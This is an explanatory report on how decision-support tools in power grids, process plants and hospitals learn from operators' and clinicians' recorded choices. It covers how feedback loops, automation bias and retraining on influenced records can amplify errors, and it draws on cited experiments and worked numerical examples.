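# Decision-support systems that learn from operators' recorded choices in critical infrastructure

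## How decision-support systems learn from operators' recorded choices

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks actions for a person who makes the final decision. In critical infrastructure (power grids, railways, air traffic control, water treatment, process plants), that person is usually a control-room operator, who monitors the plant or network on screens and changes it by remote command. Many such systems calculate their advice from physical models and written rules. Others learn some or all of it from records of operators' past actions. Once a system that learns this way is in use, the records also include choices operators made after seeing its advice, and engineers may train the next version on those choices.

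In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage grid, illustrate an operator's decisions with an example morning shift. At 7:00 the operator sees two forecast problems. An incident in one area around 9:00 would overload some lines, and simulations show three ways to correct it. An incident in another area around 8:30 has only a preventive remedy, which the operator has a couple of minutes to accept or reject. Operators can reroute power by switching line connections, change what generators produce, trim consumption by a few percent or draw on batteries. At present they mostly search for a remedy by hand, from experience, and check it in a simulator. A decision-support tool would show them a short list of candidate remedies with the expected effect of each.

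In the 9:00 case, waiting turns out to be the best course, because by 8:00 a fresh simulation shows that the problem has gone. A log that stores only commands would not record the decision to wait, so careful waiting would look the same as inattention.

### What a log entry contains, and what it usually lacks

A logged decision is a stored record of what an operator chose. To learn from it safely, an engineer would want six things in the entry:

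- the state of the plant or network at the time
- the advice on the screen, if any
- the choice, including a choice to do nothing
- whether that choice was an override, meaning that the operator rejected or changed the advice
- the operator's reason
- the result

Marot and colleagues propose a task record that covers most of this: the problem, its priority, the time left, the context, the people involved, the suggested actions with their expected effectiveness, and the decision. Real archives contain less information than the proposed record.

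The most visible gap in the records is the reason for an operator's choice. *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (Donnot, Guyon and colleagues, 2017) draws on about 485,000 snapshots of the French grid, one for every five minutes from November 2011 to August 2016. The archive did not show whether an operator had moved a breaker to relieve an overload, to allow maintenance, or to test the breaker, so the researchers had to infer the purpose to build their training pairs. They took the grid at one moment, froze its connections, imposed the production and consumption recorded some time later, and simulated the power flows. If the frozen grid violated a limit and a recorded switching action would have cured the violation, they counted that action as a remedy. For the first half of 2012 they found 81,476 unsafe simulated grids, of which 17,587 could each be cured by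 a single recorded switching action.

Records can also omit when operators acted. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) is about machines that take over the work of the heart and lungs in critically ill children. The hospital records did not give explicit times for clinicians' interventions, so the researchers defined an action as any change in a control variable above a threshold that physicians had set. This definition treats a deliberate adjustment below the threshold as no action.

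The results of operators' choices are often missing from the records too. Marot and colleagues write that people in the power sector frequently complain that the consequences of grid operations are poorly monitored, which deprives operators of feedback. Without that monitoring, a system that learns from operators' choices also lacks feedback on them.

Official guidance covers only some of the records these systems need. In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC), with partners in several other countries, issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which recommends an audit trail with timestamps, inputs and outputs. That would preserve the system's advice but not, by itself, the operator's reason or what happened afterwards. A draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, adds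 human interventions to the events that trigger a log entry. The summary in *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, lists error details, fallback steps, timestamps and user identities among the contents of the log, but no field for why someone intervened.

### Four uses of the same record

The most direct use is to copy the action. In imitation learning, engineers train a model to choose what a demonstrator chose in the same situation. Given pairs of a state *s* and an action *a* from the log, they look for the settings θ of a model π that make the total error as small as possible:

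minimise over θ: Σ loss(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes learning from recorded choices as an ordinary supervised learning problem, in which the demonstrator may be a person or a slow computer controller that needs a lot of computation. In *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained a system to copy a computer controller for a nuclear reactor that has to follow changes in electricity demand. They caution that a component's accuracy does not guarantee safety once it is installed in the plant. One reason is that a small copying error can push the plant into a state the demonstrator never reached, for which the log has no example to copy.

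An operator's choice can also serve as a training label. For example, when an operator closes an alarm as false, an engineer can use that closure as the correct answer in training a classifier for false alarms. This treats the operator's judgment as a fact about the plant, so if the alarm was real, the label is wrong and nothing in the record shows the error. Engineers can instead use an outcome label, which comes from a later event or a physical check.

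Decision-support systems could also learn operators' preferences. Marot and colleagues observe that some grid operators run many simulations before they act while others rely on expertise, and they want an assistant to adjust to each. A profile of these preferences would naturally draw on the suggestions each operator accepts or rejects. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) includes learning from operators' actions among eight core functions in a design for power, rail and air traffic. It also describes "mirroring", in which the system shows operators the patterns in their own decisions so that they notice their biases. An interface could therefore use the same profile to accommodate an operator's habits or to point them out.

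The last use is easy to overlook because it involves no retraining. A model can take past choices as an input, such as the share of similar alarms that an operator dismissed in the past month. Its output then changes whenever that share changes, even though its parameters stay fixed. Freezing a model after approval therefore doesn't necessarily stop its earlier outputs from affecting its later ones through the operator's choices.

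One product can combine several of these uses. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype assistant called CAB for grid, railway and telecom supervisors and for business-jet pilots. The operator can apply a recommendation or propose a different solution. One module saves every action of the operator and the assistant, and another retrains the part that makes recommendations. CAB therefore has all the parts a feedback loop needs, although the paper reports no retraining results. In *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems* (2025), IRT SystemX, the French research institute that led the project, lists RTE and Orange among the recipients of the technology.

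### Why engineers want this data

Donnot and colleagues expected dispatchers to accept advice more readily if it consisted of actions dispatchers had already taken, and if they could check it with their usual tools. They also thought the system could spread the best solutions from one dispatcher to the rest. Their most interesting argument is that a model can pick up dispatchers' tacit knowledge. Dispatchers may know that a certain breaker is in bad shape and so rarely use it, even if no central database lists the defect. A model fitted to their choices will rarely propose using that breaker either, whereas an optimiser working from the official data would use it freely.

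Developers also use recorded choices because other data is scarce. Serious accidents are rare, and CISA and ASD's ACSC list safety-related edge cases among the things that are hard to capture in industrial data. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of how control-room operators respond to alarms, notes that even routine operational data is hard to obtain from process plants. Engineers cannot let a model learn by trial and error on a live system; the ECMO researchers call that ethically and practically impossible in a children's intensive care unit. That leaves the logs of ordinary shifts, which hold many records of normal operation and almost none of abnormal operation.

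In a log of operators' choices, avoiding an action because of a worn breaker looks the same as avoiding it out of bad habit, because the log gives no reason. Donnot and colleagues assume that dispatchers' security decisions are "optimally efficient, given available information". This assumption lets them copy those decisions instead of optimising, but it also excludes operator error from the start. As a safeguard, a simulator tests every proposed action before a dispatcher sees it, which can stop a proposal that would overload a line. The simulator cannot recover good actions that dispatchers have needlessly avoided, because the model will seldom propose them.

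### Feedback loops and the terms around them

A feedback loop occurs when a model's output influences the data that it or its successor later learns from. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops into five types by which part of the process a decision changes. Its examples come from lending, hiring, policing and similar fields. The control-room versions below are hypothetical.

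| Loop | What the decision changes | Control-room version | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Which cases or people come before the system | After poor advice in storms, operators consult the tool only on calm days | Representation: some conditions are scarce in the data |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | An operator's own habits move towards the advice | Historical: the data is accurate, but past decisions shaped what it describes |
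| Feature | The measurements the model receives | A count of accepted suggestions rises with each acceptance | Measurement: the input is a poor stand-in for the real quantity |
| Machine-learning model | The data for retraining or testing | Staff investigate only the alarms that the tool escalates | Representation, and evaluation: the test data is skewed too |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A preventive switch removes the overload that the tool forecast | Measurement: the recorded result reflects the intervention |

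In a control room, the outcome loop is a sign of success. If an operator acts on a correct warning and prevents an overload, the record shows a warning with no overload after it. Retraining that ignores the operator's action would count that warning as a false alarm.

Loops of different types can run at once. Some also have what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial form, in which the people affected respond strategically. For example, an operator might accept advice on screen to avoid filling in an override form, then correct the setting by hand. Pagan and colleagues also advise against the common labels "positive" and "negative", because engineers use them to mean amplifying and damping while others use them to mean good and bad. They prefer to ask whether the system settles, and whether the state it settles into is desirable.

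Their simulations of a recommender system with 1,000 users show why the second part of that question matters. In one run, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and the group with less initial interest in the content fell from 504 members to 89 before stabilizing. In another run, the loop helped, as new clicks over 50,000 steps corrected the system's initial underestimate of one group's interest. But each of those clicks was accurate evidence of what the user wanted. An operator's acceptance of advice is much weaker evidence that the advice was right, so there is little reason to expect the same self-correction in a control room.

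*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, 2024) also treats error amplification as one possible result of repeated training. Few studies have tested remedies. For *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over several rounds of model updates. Of those, 22 concerned recommender systems and none concerned a control room. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, a tool that proposes plans to manage grid congestion in a working control room, as one of the first of its kind, and they leave learning between tool and operator to future research.

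Automation bias is relying on a machine's output so heavily that one misses or discounts contrary evidence. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this risk, writing that operators may miss critical safety information if the AI misses it, and laboratory experiments have measured automation bias directly. An accepted error is a wrong decision that nobody corrected, so the log records it as correct. Automation bias is one source of accepted errors, but operators also make them without a machine. Entrenchment occurs when the system recommends a habit, good or bad, back to the operators who supplied it, making the habit more uniform and harder to change.

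Drift in practice is the gradual movement of everyday operation away from the limits or procedures originally approved. It can happen without a learning system. Accident investigators found it at the Texas City refinery and in the operation of the pipeline that burst near Marshall, Michigan. A learning system can add to drift by treating past departures from those limits or procedures as normal.

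Data drift is a change in the inputs a model receives, such as readings from a new type of pump or a grid with many more wind farms. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe the resulting loss of accuracy as model drift and recommend monitoring for it. Data drift changes P(*s*), the frequency of different states, whereas drift in practice starts with a change in P(*a* | *s*), what operators do in a given state. A monitor that tracks only the inputs can therefore miss a change in practice. In time the new practice may alter the inputs too, for instance if a tank routinely runs fuller than before. Even then, a team that resets the monitor's baseline at every retraining will include the change in the new baseline.

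### A worked example: from 60% to 95%

Suppose a power line is often close to its limit on winter evenings, and operators have two plausible responses, A and B. Without advice, 60% of operators choose A. Engineers train a model on the log of these choices, and because A is more common, the model recommends it every time. The operators who favoured A keep choosing it, and half of the other 40% follow the advice, so A now makes up 80% of the logged choices.

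Write *h* for the share who would choose A unaided, and *c* for the fraction of the rest who follow the recommendation. The logged share *q* is then

q = h + c(1 − h)

With *h* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.5 this gives 0.8. The rates are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic.

The next round depends more on the operators than on the retraining, because a model refitted to the new log still recommends A. If operators' own habits don't change, A's share of the log stays at 80%. But habits may come to match the log, as new staff learn by watching colleagues and experienced staff stop working out when B would be better. Then *h* rises to 0.8, and A's share of the log rises to 90% and then 95%.

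| Round | Habits fixed: A unaided | Habits fixed: A in log | Habits match log: A unaided | Habits match log: A in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |

Partial adaptation only slows this decline. If operators' habits move a fifth of the way towards the logged choices in each round, the share who would choose B unaided falls by a tenth per round instead of by half. It still approaches zero unless training, a rule or an incident counteracts the decline.

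An engineering team is most likely to track how often the model agrees with recent operator decisions. Since the model always recommends A, its agreement rate equals the share of A in the log, which rises from 60% in the original records to 80%, then 90%, then 95%. The advice is the same in every round and no outcome on the grid has improved, though the rising rate looks like steady improvement on a dashboard. If B was the right response in this state, each operator who switched to A made an error by accepting the model's recommendation, and the rate rose because it counted those errors as correct answers.

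The evidence that could reveal the mistake shrinks at the same time, because the log's action coverage falls. Action coverage is how fully a log contains examples of the different actions possible in each situation. The original log held 400 examples of B per 1,000 occurrences. By the third round of adapting habits, the log holds 50, which leaves far fewer examples for comparing results.

The team cannot tell from the log column alone how much of the 80% reflects the operators' own judgement. It can find out by hiding the advice in a random sample of cases or, where that would be unsafe, by asking operators to enter their choice before the advice appears. If operators' habits are fixed, A's share of these choices stays at 60% in every round. If their habits are adapting, it climbs from 60% to 80% to 90%, which shows that A is becoming entrenched. Establishing whether A deserves to be chosen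 so often requires outcome labels or an independent review of the decisions.

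## Experiments on how people follow machine advice and pass its errors on

The worked example used assumed values for how many operators follow advice they would not have chosen unaided (*c*) and how fast their own habits (*h*) move towards the log. Experiments have measured versions of both, but most participants were students or members of the public, and the experiments most like a control room did not test what happens when the advice is wrong.

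### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks falling tank pressure because no alarm sounded. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. For example, an operator might close a valve that a tool wrongly identified as faulty, even though flow readings on the next screen indicated that the fault was elsewhere.

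The difference matters for retraining because the two errors leave different traces in the log. A commission error appears as accepted advice, so reviewers can find it by re-examining those entries. An omission error usually leaves no entry, so the period looks like normal operation, and a model trained on it will treat the same readings as needing no action. An audit sample therefore has to include periods when neither the machine nor the operator acted.

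Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied errors of omission and commission in flight simulations in the 1990s. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) briefly summarizes Skitka's work and reports that people with a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse than people with no aid. It gives error rates of 55% for omissions and nearly 100% for commissions. Those rates apply only to the moments when the aid failed, and the summary does not separate the experiments behind them, so they are more useful as history than as estimates for a modern control room.

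*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews this literature for nuclear safety specialists and describes a result from early cockpit simulations. Some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not. What operators say they would do is therefore a poor guide to whether they would challenge bad advice.

Some evidence also comes from systems in use. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. According to an analysis Stein cites, unwarranted trust in the classification was a primary contributing factor, and training had put too little weight on independent checks.

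### How often professionals follow wrong advice

In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), 32 professional pilots decided where to divert a flight, in four groups of eight that worked under different conditions. In one scenario the AI system favoured Hanover, which pilots had reason to avoid because of its traffic. Between one and six pilots in each group chose it. With groups this small, one pilot changes a group's rate by 12.5 percentage points. The airline in the scenario also preferred Hanover, so the AI system was not the only influence. The display, which marked slightly wet runways in red, could still influence pilots who saw no recommendation.

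Clinical trials are larger, and Stein reports a randomised study across 13 US states in which clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points above baseline, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations barely helped, as clinicians who received them with the biased model were still 9.1 points below baseline. A tool that behaved like the biased model in some cases would have to behave like the accurate one in roughly 72% to 80% of cases to keep clinicians at their baseline accuracy. Across several other studies in Stein's review, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

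Experience helps people resist machine errors but does not fully protect them. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025), novice pilots often trusted a misleading GPS despite visible inconsistencies, while experts were more cautious. Student pilots trusted it even though they reported less confidence than the others. GPS is an instrument rather than an adviser, so this is indirect evidence about decision support.

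People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a system's recommendation and could then switch. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other, and in both samples they followed wrong advice less often than they rejected correct advice. People who reject correct advice lose the improvement it can bring. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged which patients would need urgent care, and more accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%.

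In a system that learns from operators, an override is weak evidence that the advice was wrong. Engineers who treat every override as a correction will train the next model on operators' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

### Why no single rate applies to every control room

These results vary partly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used domain experts on tasks that fitted their work. Five of the nine that did recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn small sums per task and have little reason to check each answer. An operator responsible for a plant has much more reason to check, so rates of automation bias are probably higher in online studies than in control rooms.

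The effect of difficulty is less clear. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) describes two studies in which people often relied on AI appropriately in easy decisions but far too much in difficult ones. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found the opposite in a simulated ship-collision task, where participants followed the aid less on harder problems. However, the experimenters had made the aid less accurate on those problems, so following it less was partly sensible. A control-room tool may well have the same weakness, since rare and difficult situations have the fewest examples in the log. It therefore matters whether operators notice when the tool is less accurate.

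The effect of time pressure is also unsettled, since the earlier research that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reviews for pathologists has conflicting results. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally responsible made fewer errors of both kinds, but having only to comply with a procedure did not have this effect. Teams were no better than individuals at catching problems that the automation had failed to flag, so adding a second operator may not help catch them.

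A plant will have to measure its own value of *c* with its own operators and tool. Researchers have come closest to this in simulated process plants.

### AI support in a simulated chemical plant

*Managing the unexpected* reports an experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and their average age was 25. The researchers divided them into four groups and added one kind of support at a time: first alarms ranked by priority, then procedures on screen instead of on paper, and finally AI advice on the cause of a fault and how to recover from it. All the groups faced the same three faults. Two affected the pressure in a methanol tank, and the last set off a flood of alarms and could have overheated the reactor.

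AI advice sped up reaction and recovery in both tank scenarios. In the easier one, however, almost everyone succeeded with or without it. In the alarm flood, participants with AI advice acknowledged more alarms than those with on-screen procedures alone, but the paper found no other significant difference between them. Two statistical models of the same data even disagree about which set-up gave the best chance of success in the flood:

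| Support | Chance of success, Bayesian network | Chance of success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The likely reason is that the logistic regression has a single coefficient for "group", numbered 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady trend from the least support to the most, while the Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another, can estimate each group separately. The direct comparisons of error rates are more reliable, and they show a significant improvement from ranking the alarms but not from adding the AI.

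The same experiment tested whether operators' behaviour can reveal that they are about to fail. The Bayesian network used data that a real plant could record, such as the number of alarms, the number acknowledged and the number of plant screens opened. It classified 89.5% of runs correctly and caught 78% of the failures. A model that always predicted success would have classified about 72% of the test runs correctly. The number of alarms was the most informative input, and the speed of the operator's first action carried no useful information.

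This is a promising use of logs because the model learned from outcome labels, such as whether the reactor reached its upper temperature alarm. But the inputs were totals for a whole run, and operators who are failing cause more alarms, so the prediction partly reflects failures already under way. The paper does not establish how early in a run the warning would come.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used the same simulated plant to compare 47 people with and without AI advice. The study is part of the same research project, so it is not an independent replication. AI users acted faster, but the two groups recovered the plant about equally well. The paper contradicts itself on situational awareness, which was higher with AI advice according to the abstract but lower according to the results section. Eye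 tracking showed that AI users looked at the suggestion more than at the procedure, and they opened fewer plant screens. They may have been working efficiently or checking less, and only a test with wrong advice could show which.

There was no such case. Abbas and colleagues assumed the AI's suggested settings were optimal and measured participants' error by how far their settings were from the suggested ones. Recovery was slower when the distance was larger, which supports the assumption for these faults. In a plant where the advice could be wrong, this measure would count a correct override as an operator error, the same flaw as the agreement rate has in the worked example.

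*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adds observations from the four-group experiment. Many participants with AI support used the on-screen procedures instead. Some turned to the AI only when they were short of time, and some stopped using it when it seemed to conflict with the procedure. Participants also often forgot to press the button that acknowledged a suggestion, so a log of button presses would have recorded those suggestions as ignored even when participants had followed them.

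### How a small bias grows between people and a model

All of these experiments measured reliance over a session of at most a few hours, and none trained a model on the participants' answers. Zhang found in a doctoral thesis that lay users become especially prone to over-rely on AI after repeated use. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced errors from people to a model and back to people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*.

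The first task had a known answer. Fifty people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Each person did this 100 times. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This small bias was already fading as they practised.

Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on those 5,000 answers. On new sets of faces, the model answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained it on the true answers instead, it was 96% accurate and showed almost no bias.

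Finally, 50 new people did the task alone and then with the model. Alone, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the next 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They switched in 33% of the trials where the model disagreed, which is this experiment's equivalent of *c*. The answers they gave before seeing the model's, which measure *h* directly, also moved towards the model's. These were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block.

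For comparison, Glickman and Sharot ran the same chain with people in place of the model:

| Share of answers that were "more sad" (true share 50%) | Chain with a model | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| Original participants | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Model or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New participants, alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants, during the interaction | 56.3% | 51.5% |

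Neither increase in the human chain was statistically significant. New participants switched in only 11% of disagreements with another person, compared with 33% of disagreements with the model. Part of this gap came from how the answers were labeled. When the experimenters presented the model's answers as a person's, the switching rate fell to 17%, and when they presented people's answers as an AI's, it was 32%. The bias still grew in both mislabeled conditions, but less than when people knew they were using the AI.

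The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. A classifier of this kind picks whichever answer it estimates to be more likely, so it answers "more sad" whenever

P(more sad | *s*) > 1/2

If people call an ambiguous kind of set sad 53% of the time, the model's best guess for that kind of set is "more sad" every time. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by varying the labels. When they trained the model on true answers with 3% switched towards "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight lean, it classified every set as "more sad". The model in the worked example recommended A every time for the same reason.

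This suggests that exaggeration in control rooms will be worst where operators disagree with each other, or where the log lacks the information that explains their choices. Engineers can check for it before release, without outcome labels, by comparing how often the model recommends each action with how often operators chose it in similar conditions. This comparison would reveal a gap like the one between 53% and 65%.

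A further experiment with 120 people showed that algorithms can also improve people's own judgments. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points made their estimates drift upward. In a follow-up where 50 people used only that algorithm, the drift reached about 5 points. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but participants believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

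Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the new participants' answers, so it is only an inference that the bias would keep growing over several rounds of retraining. Judging faces in half a second is also very different from running a plant, where operators have procedures, instruments and time to see the results of their decisions. Seeing those results could correct a bias that these participants had little chance to notice, depending on how quickly and clearly the effects of a wrong decision appear.

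### Recording the operator's judgement first

The simplest countermeasure to over-reliance is to ask operators to enter their choice before the advice appears, which is also the worked example's suggestion for measuring habits. The log then keeps the initial choice, the advice and the final decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance.

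Glickman and Sharot's results show that this benefit is limited, because their participants became more biased even though they answered first in every trial. Deciding first can stop the advice from anchoring the current decision, but it cannot remove the influence of earlier advice. An initial choice is therefore a cleaner training label than a final one, but it is not independent of the tool's advice once the tool has been in use for a while.

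Recording unaided answers is mainly useful for detecting drift. The experimenters could see the drift from 49.9% to 61.4% only because they had recorded unaided answers both before they introduced the model and while it was in use. An operating company would need to start recording before it switches the tool on, because it can't collect a clean baseline afterwards.

An extra entry takes time, and operators have the least time in the situations that matter most. Participants in the simulated plant often forgot to make a single click, so requiring an extra entry during an alarm flood would probably produce careless answers or none. It is more realistic to require the entry for a random sample of routine decisions on live shifts and to cover emergencies in simulator exercises.

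### Inserting known faults

In a seeded-fault test, trainers deliberately put a wrong recommendation into a simulator exercise, or remove a warning that the system should have given, and count how many operators notice. A programme needs both kinds of fault, because wrong recommendations test whether operators follow bad advice (errors of commission) and missing warnings test whether they overlook problems the system doesn't flag (errors of omission). Because the trainers know the right answer, they can identify errors that would otherwise be logged as accepted advice.

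Laboratory studies already test how people respond to deliberate errors in machine advice. In one that Stein cites, researchers corrupted a system that interprets heart traces, and the diagnostic accuracy of junior doctors using it fell from 57% to 48%. Control rooms could probably use the same method for routine testing, since it needs only a simulator and a list of plausible errors.

Small tests can't show that operators rarely miss faults. If operators catch all 20 seeded faults, and each fault is an independent trial, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, because (1 − 0.14)²⁰ is about 0.05. With 100 faults and no misses, the limit falls to about 3%. Operators may also be more alert in an exercise than on a quiet night shift, so the tests are likely to underestimate how often they miss faults in normal work.

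Deliberately giving operators false recommendations on a live plant would be dangerous unless something blocked the resulting commands. Replaying a past shift on a separate screen avoids that risk. In either case, engineers must keep these test cases out of the retraining data, or the next model will learn from the false recommendations that operators accepted.

### Training on examples of machine error

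Operators can also practise with a system that fails. Stein's review finds that in aviation training, exposing people to deliberate failures reduces automation bias more reliably than only warning them that failures are possible, though it does not eliminate the bias. The weaker effect of warnings fits with Glickman and Sharot's finding that people underestimated the influence of the biased algorithm, since someone who does not notice the influence has no reason to apply the warning.

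In the ship-collision experiments, explaining the aid beforehand improved participants' performance but also made them follow it more often. Greater compliance is useful when the aid is mostly accurate, but if a model has learned a bad habit from operators' recorded choices, greater compliance would spread that habit faster.

The examples also go out of date. Retraining can remove errors that operators have learned to recognise and introduce new ones, so a course based on an earlier version may teach operators to look for the wrong errors. Each new version needs its own examples, which engineers can collect before release by comparing its recommendations with independently reviewed decisions.

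## Hospital prediction models retrained on records they have influenced

Glickman and Sharot trained one model on people's answers and did not retrain it. Medical researchers have simulated many rounds of retraining, because hospitals have both the problem and the data to study it. A hospital's electronic health record supplies both a prediction model's inputs and the outcomes engineers train it on. When the model's warning changes a patient's treatment, the treatment and its result go into the same record. Hospitals also reliably record outcomes such as death, whereas grid operators often get no record of what their decisions led to.

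Freezing the model is unsafe because patient data can change. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) reports that the COVID-19 pandemic changed patient data so much that one sepsis detection model had to be withdrawn from service. The usual advice is to retrain on newer records, but these include patients whom the model has already affected.

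A hospital prediction model can corrupt the records later used to retrain it in two ways. Clinicians who act on a wrong warning can cause the death it predicted, so the records show a death for a patient who would otherwise have lived. If the warning is correct, acting on it can prevent the death, and the records then show that a high-risk patient survived.

The evidence for both comes mainly from simulation. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reported that such loops were known from predictive policing but had not yet been observed in healthcare. The later studies alter the labels in real patient records the way a model in use might have.

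### When a wrong prediction becomes the label

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of an intensive care patient whom a model wrongly predicts will die. Clinicians who trust the model may switch the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without attempting a cure. The patient then dies, and the wrong prediction looks correct in the record. The opposite error does not change the recorded outcome, because a patient whom the model wrongly predicts will survive still receives treatment and dies anyway.

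Their follow-up, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, writes this as a rule for the recorded label ŷ:

ŷ = 1 if y = 1, or if y = 0 and the model predicts 1 and z = 1; otherwise ŷ = 0

Here *y* is the outcome the patient would have had without the model (1 for death, 0 for survival), and *z* is a random variable that equals 1 with probability *p*. So *p* is the chance that a false prediction of death leads to a recorded death. Most of the simulations set *p* to 1, which means clinicians always follow the model and every false warning comes true. Both papers describe this as a worst case.

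The 2020 simulation used 31,269 intensive care stays at one American hospital, where about 10% of patients died. The first model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. In a batch of 1,000 patients, that is 180 of the 900 survivors. With *p* = 1, the record for that batch shows 280 deaths instead of 100. Nearly two-thirds of those deaths are the model's errors, yet every warning it gave appears correct when checked against the record.

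Adam and colleagues kept a separate test set with true labels, which a real hospital would not have. On that set, the false positive rate of a logistic regression model rose throughout 50 updates, while its AUC hardly changed. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. The loop had shifted the cut-off between "will die" and "will live" without changing the ranking, so a steady AUC is poor evidence that no loop exists. In another run, with random forests updated year by year, the loop did lower AUC. A model frozen in 1997 outperformed one retrained inside the loop, although retraining on clean labels would have beaten both.

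The choice of training data strongly affected the rise in false positives. Refitting on all the data gathered so far, including the original records, produced one of the smallest rises. Refitting on the past year alone was one of the worst options, although earlier research on the same hospital had favoured it because it adapted fastest to a new record system. Similarly, the 2022 paper found that frequent updates did extra harm when a sliding window discarded old data, but not when engineers kept it. A control-room team that retrains every month on the latest quarter's log would be using the riskier design.

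More flexible models also deteriorated faster, because they can fit the false labels more closely. When the first model wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, a four-layer neural network lost much more accuracy than logistic regression. At 10%, the difference was unclear.

In simulations by Adam and colleagues, models deteriorated considerably more slowly when sceptical clinicians rejected some of their errors. One comparison was between a model that wrongly flagged 20% of survivors, with half of those errors reaching the record, and a model that wrongly flagged 10%, with all of its errors reaching the record. Both began with about the same number of false labels, but the first deteriorated less. A stricter threshold removes only borderline errors, while the simulated clinicians also corrected some that the model was confident about. However, the simulation picked the corrected errors at random.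 Real clinicians and operators are more likely to catch implausible errors and miss plausible ones, so the benefit in practice may be smaller.

### When successful treatment hides the risk

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when the model is right and treatment works. In an invented example that illustrates the problem, a group of similar patients has a 40% risk of death without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more. Engineers train each new model on the latest round of patients, without data on who was treated.

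| Round | Predicted risk | Do doctors treat? | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

Each model's predictions are accurate for its training data. The 20% score in round 2 is the true risk with treatment, but the doctors read it as the risk without treatment and stop treating. Of every 1,000 patients, 200 die in one round and 400 in the next.

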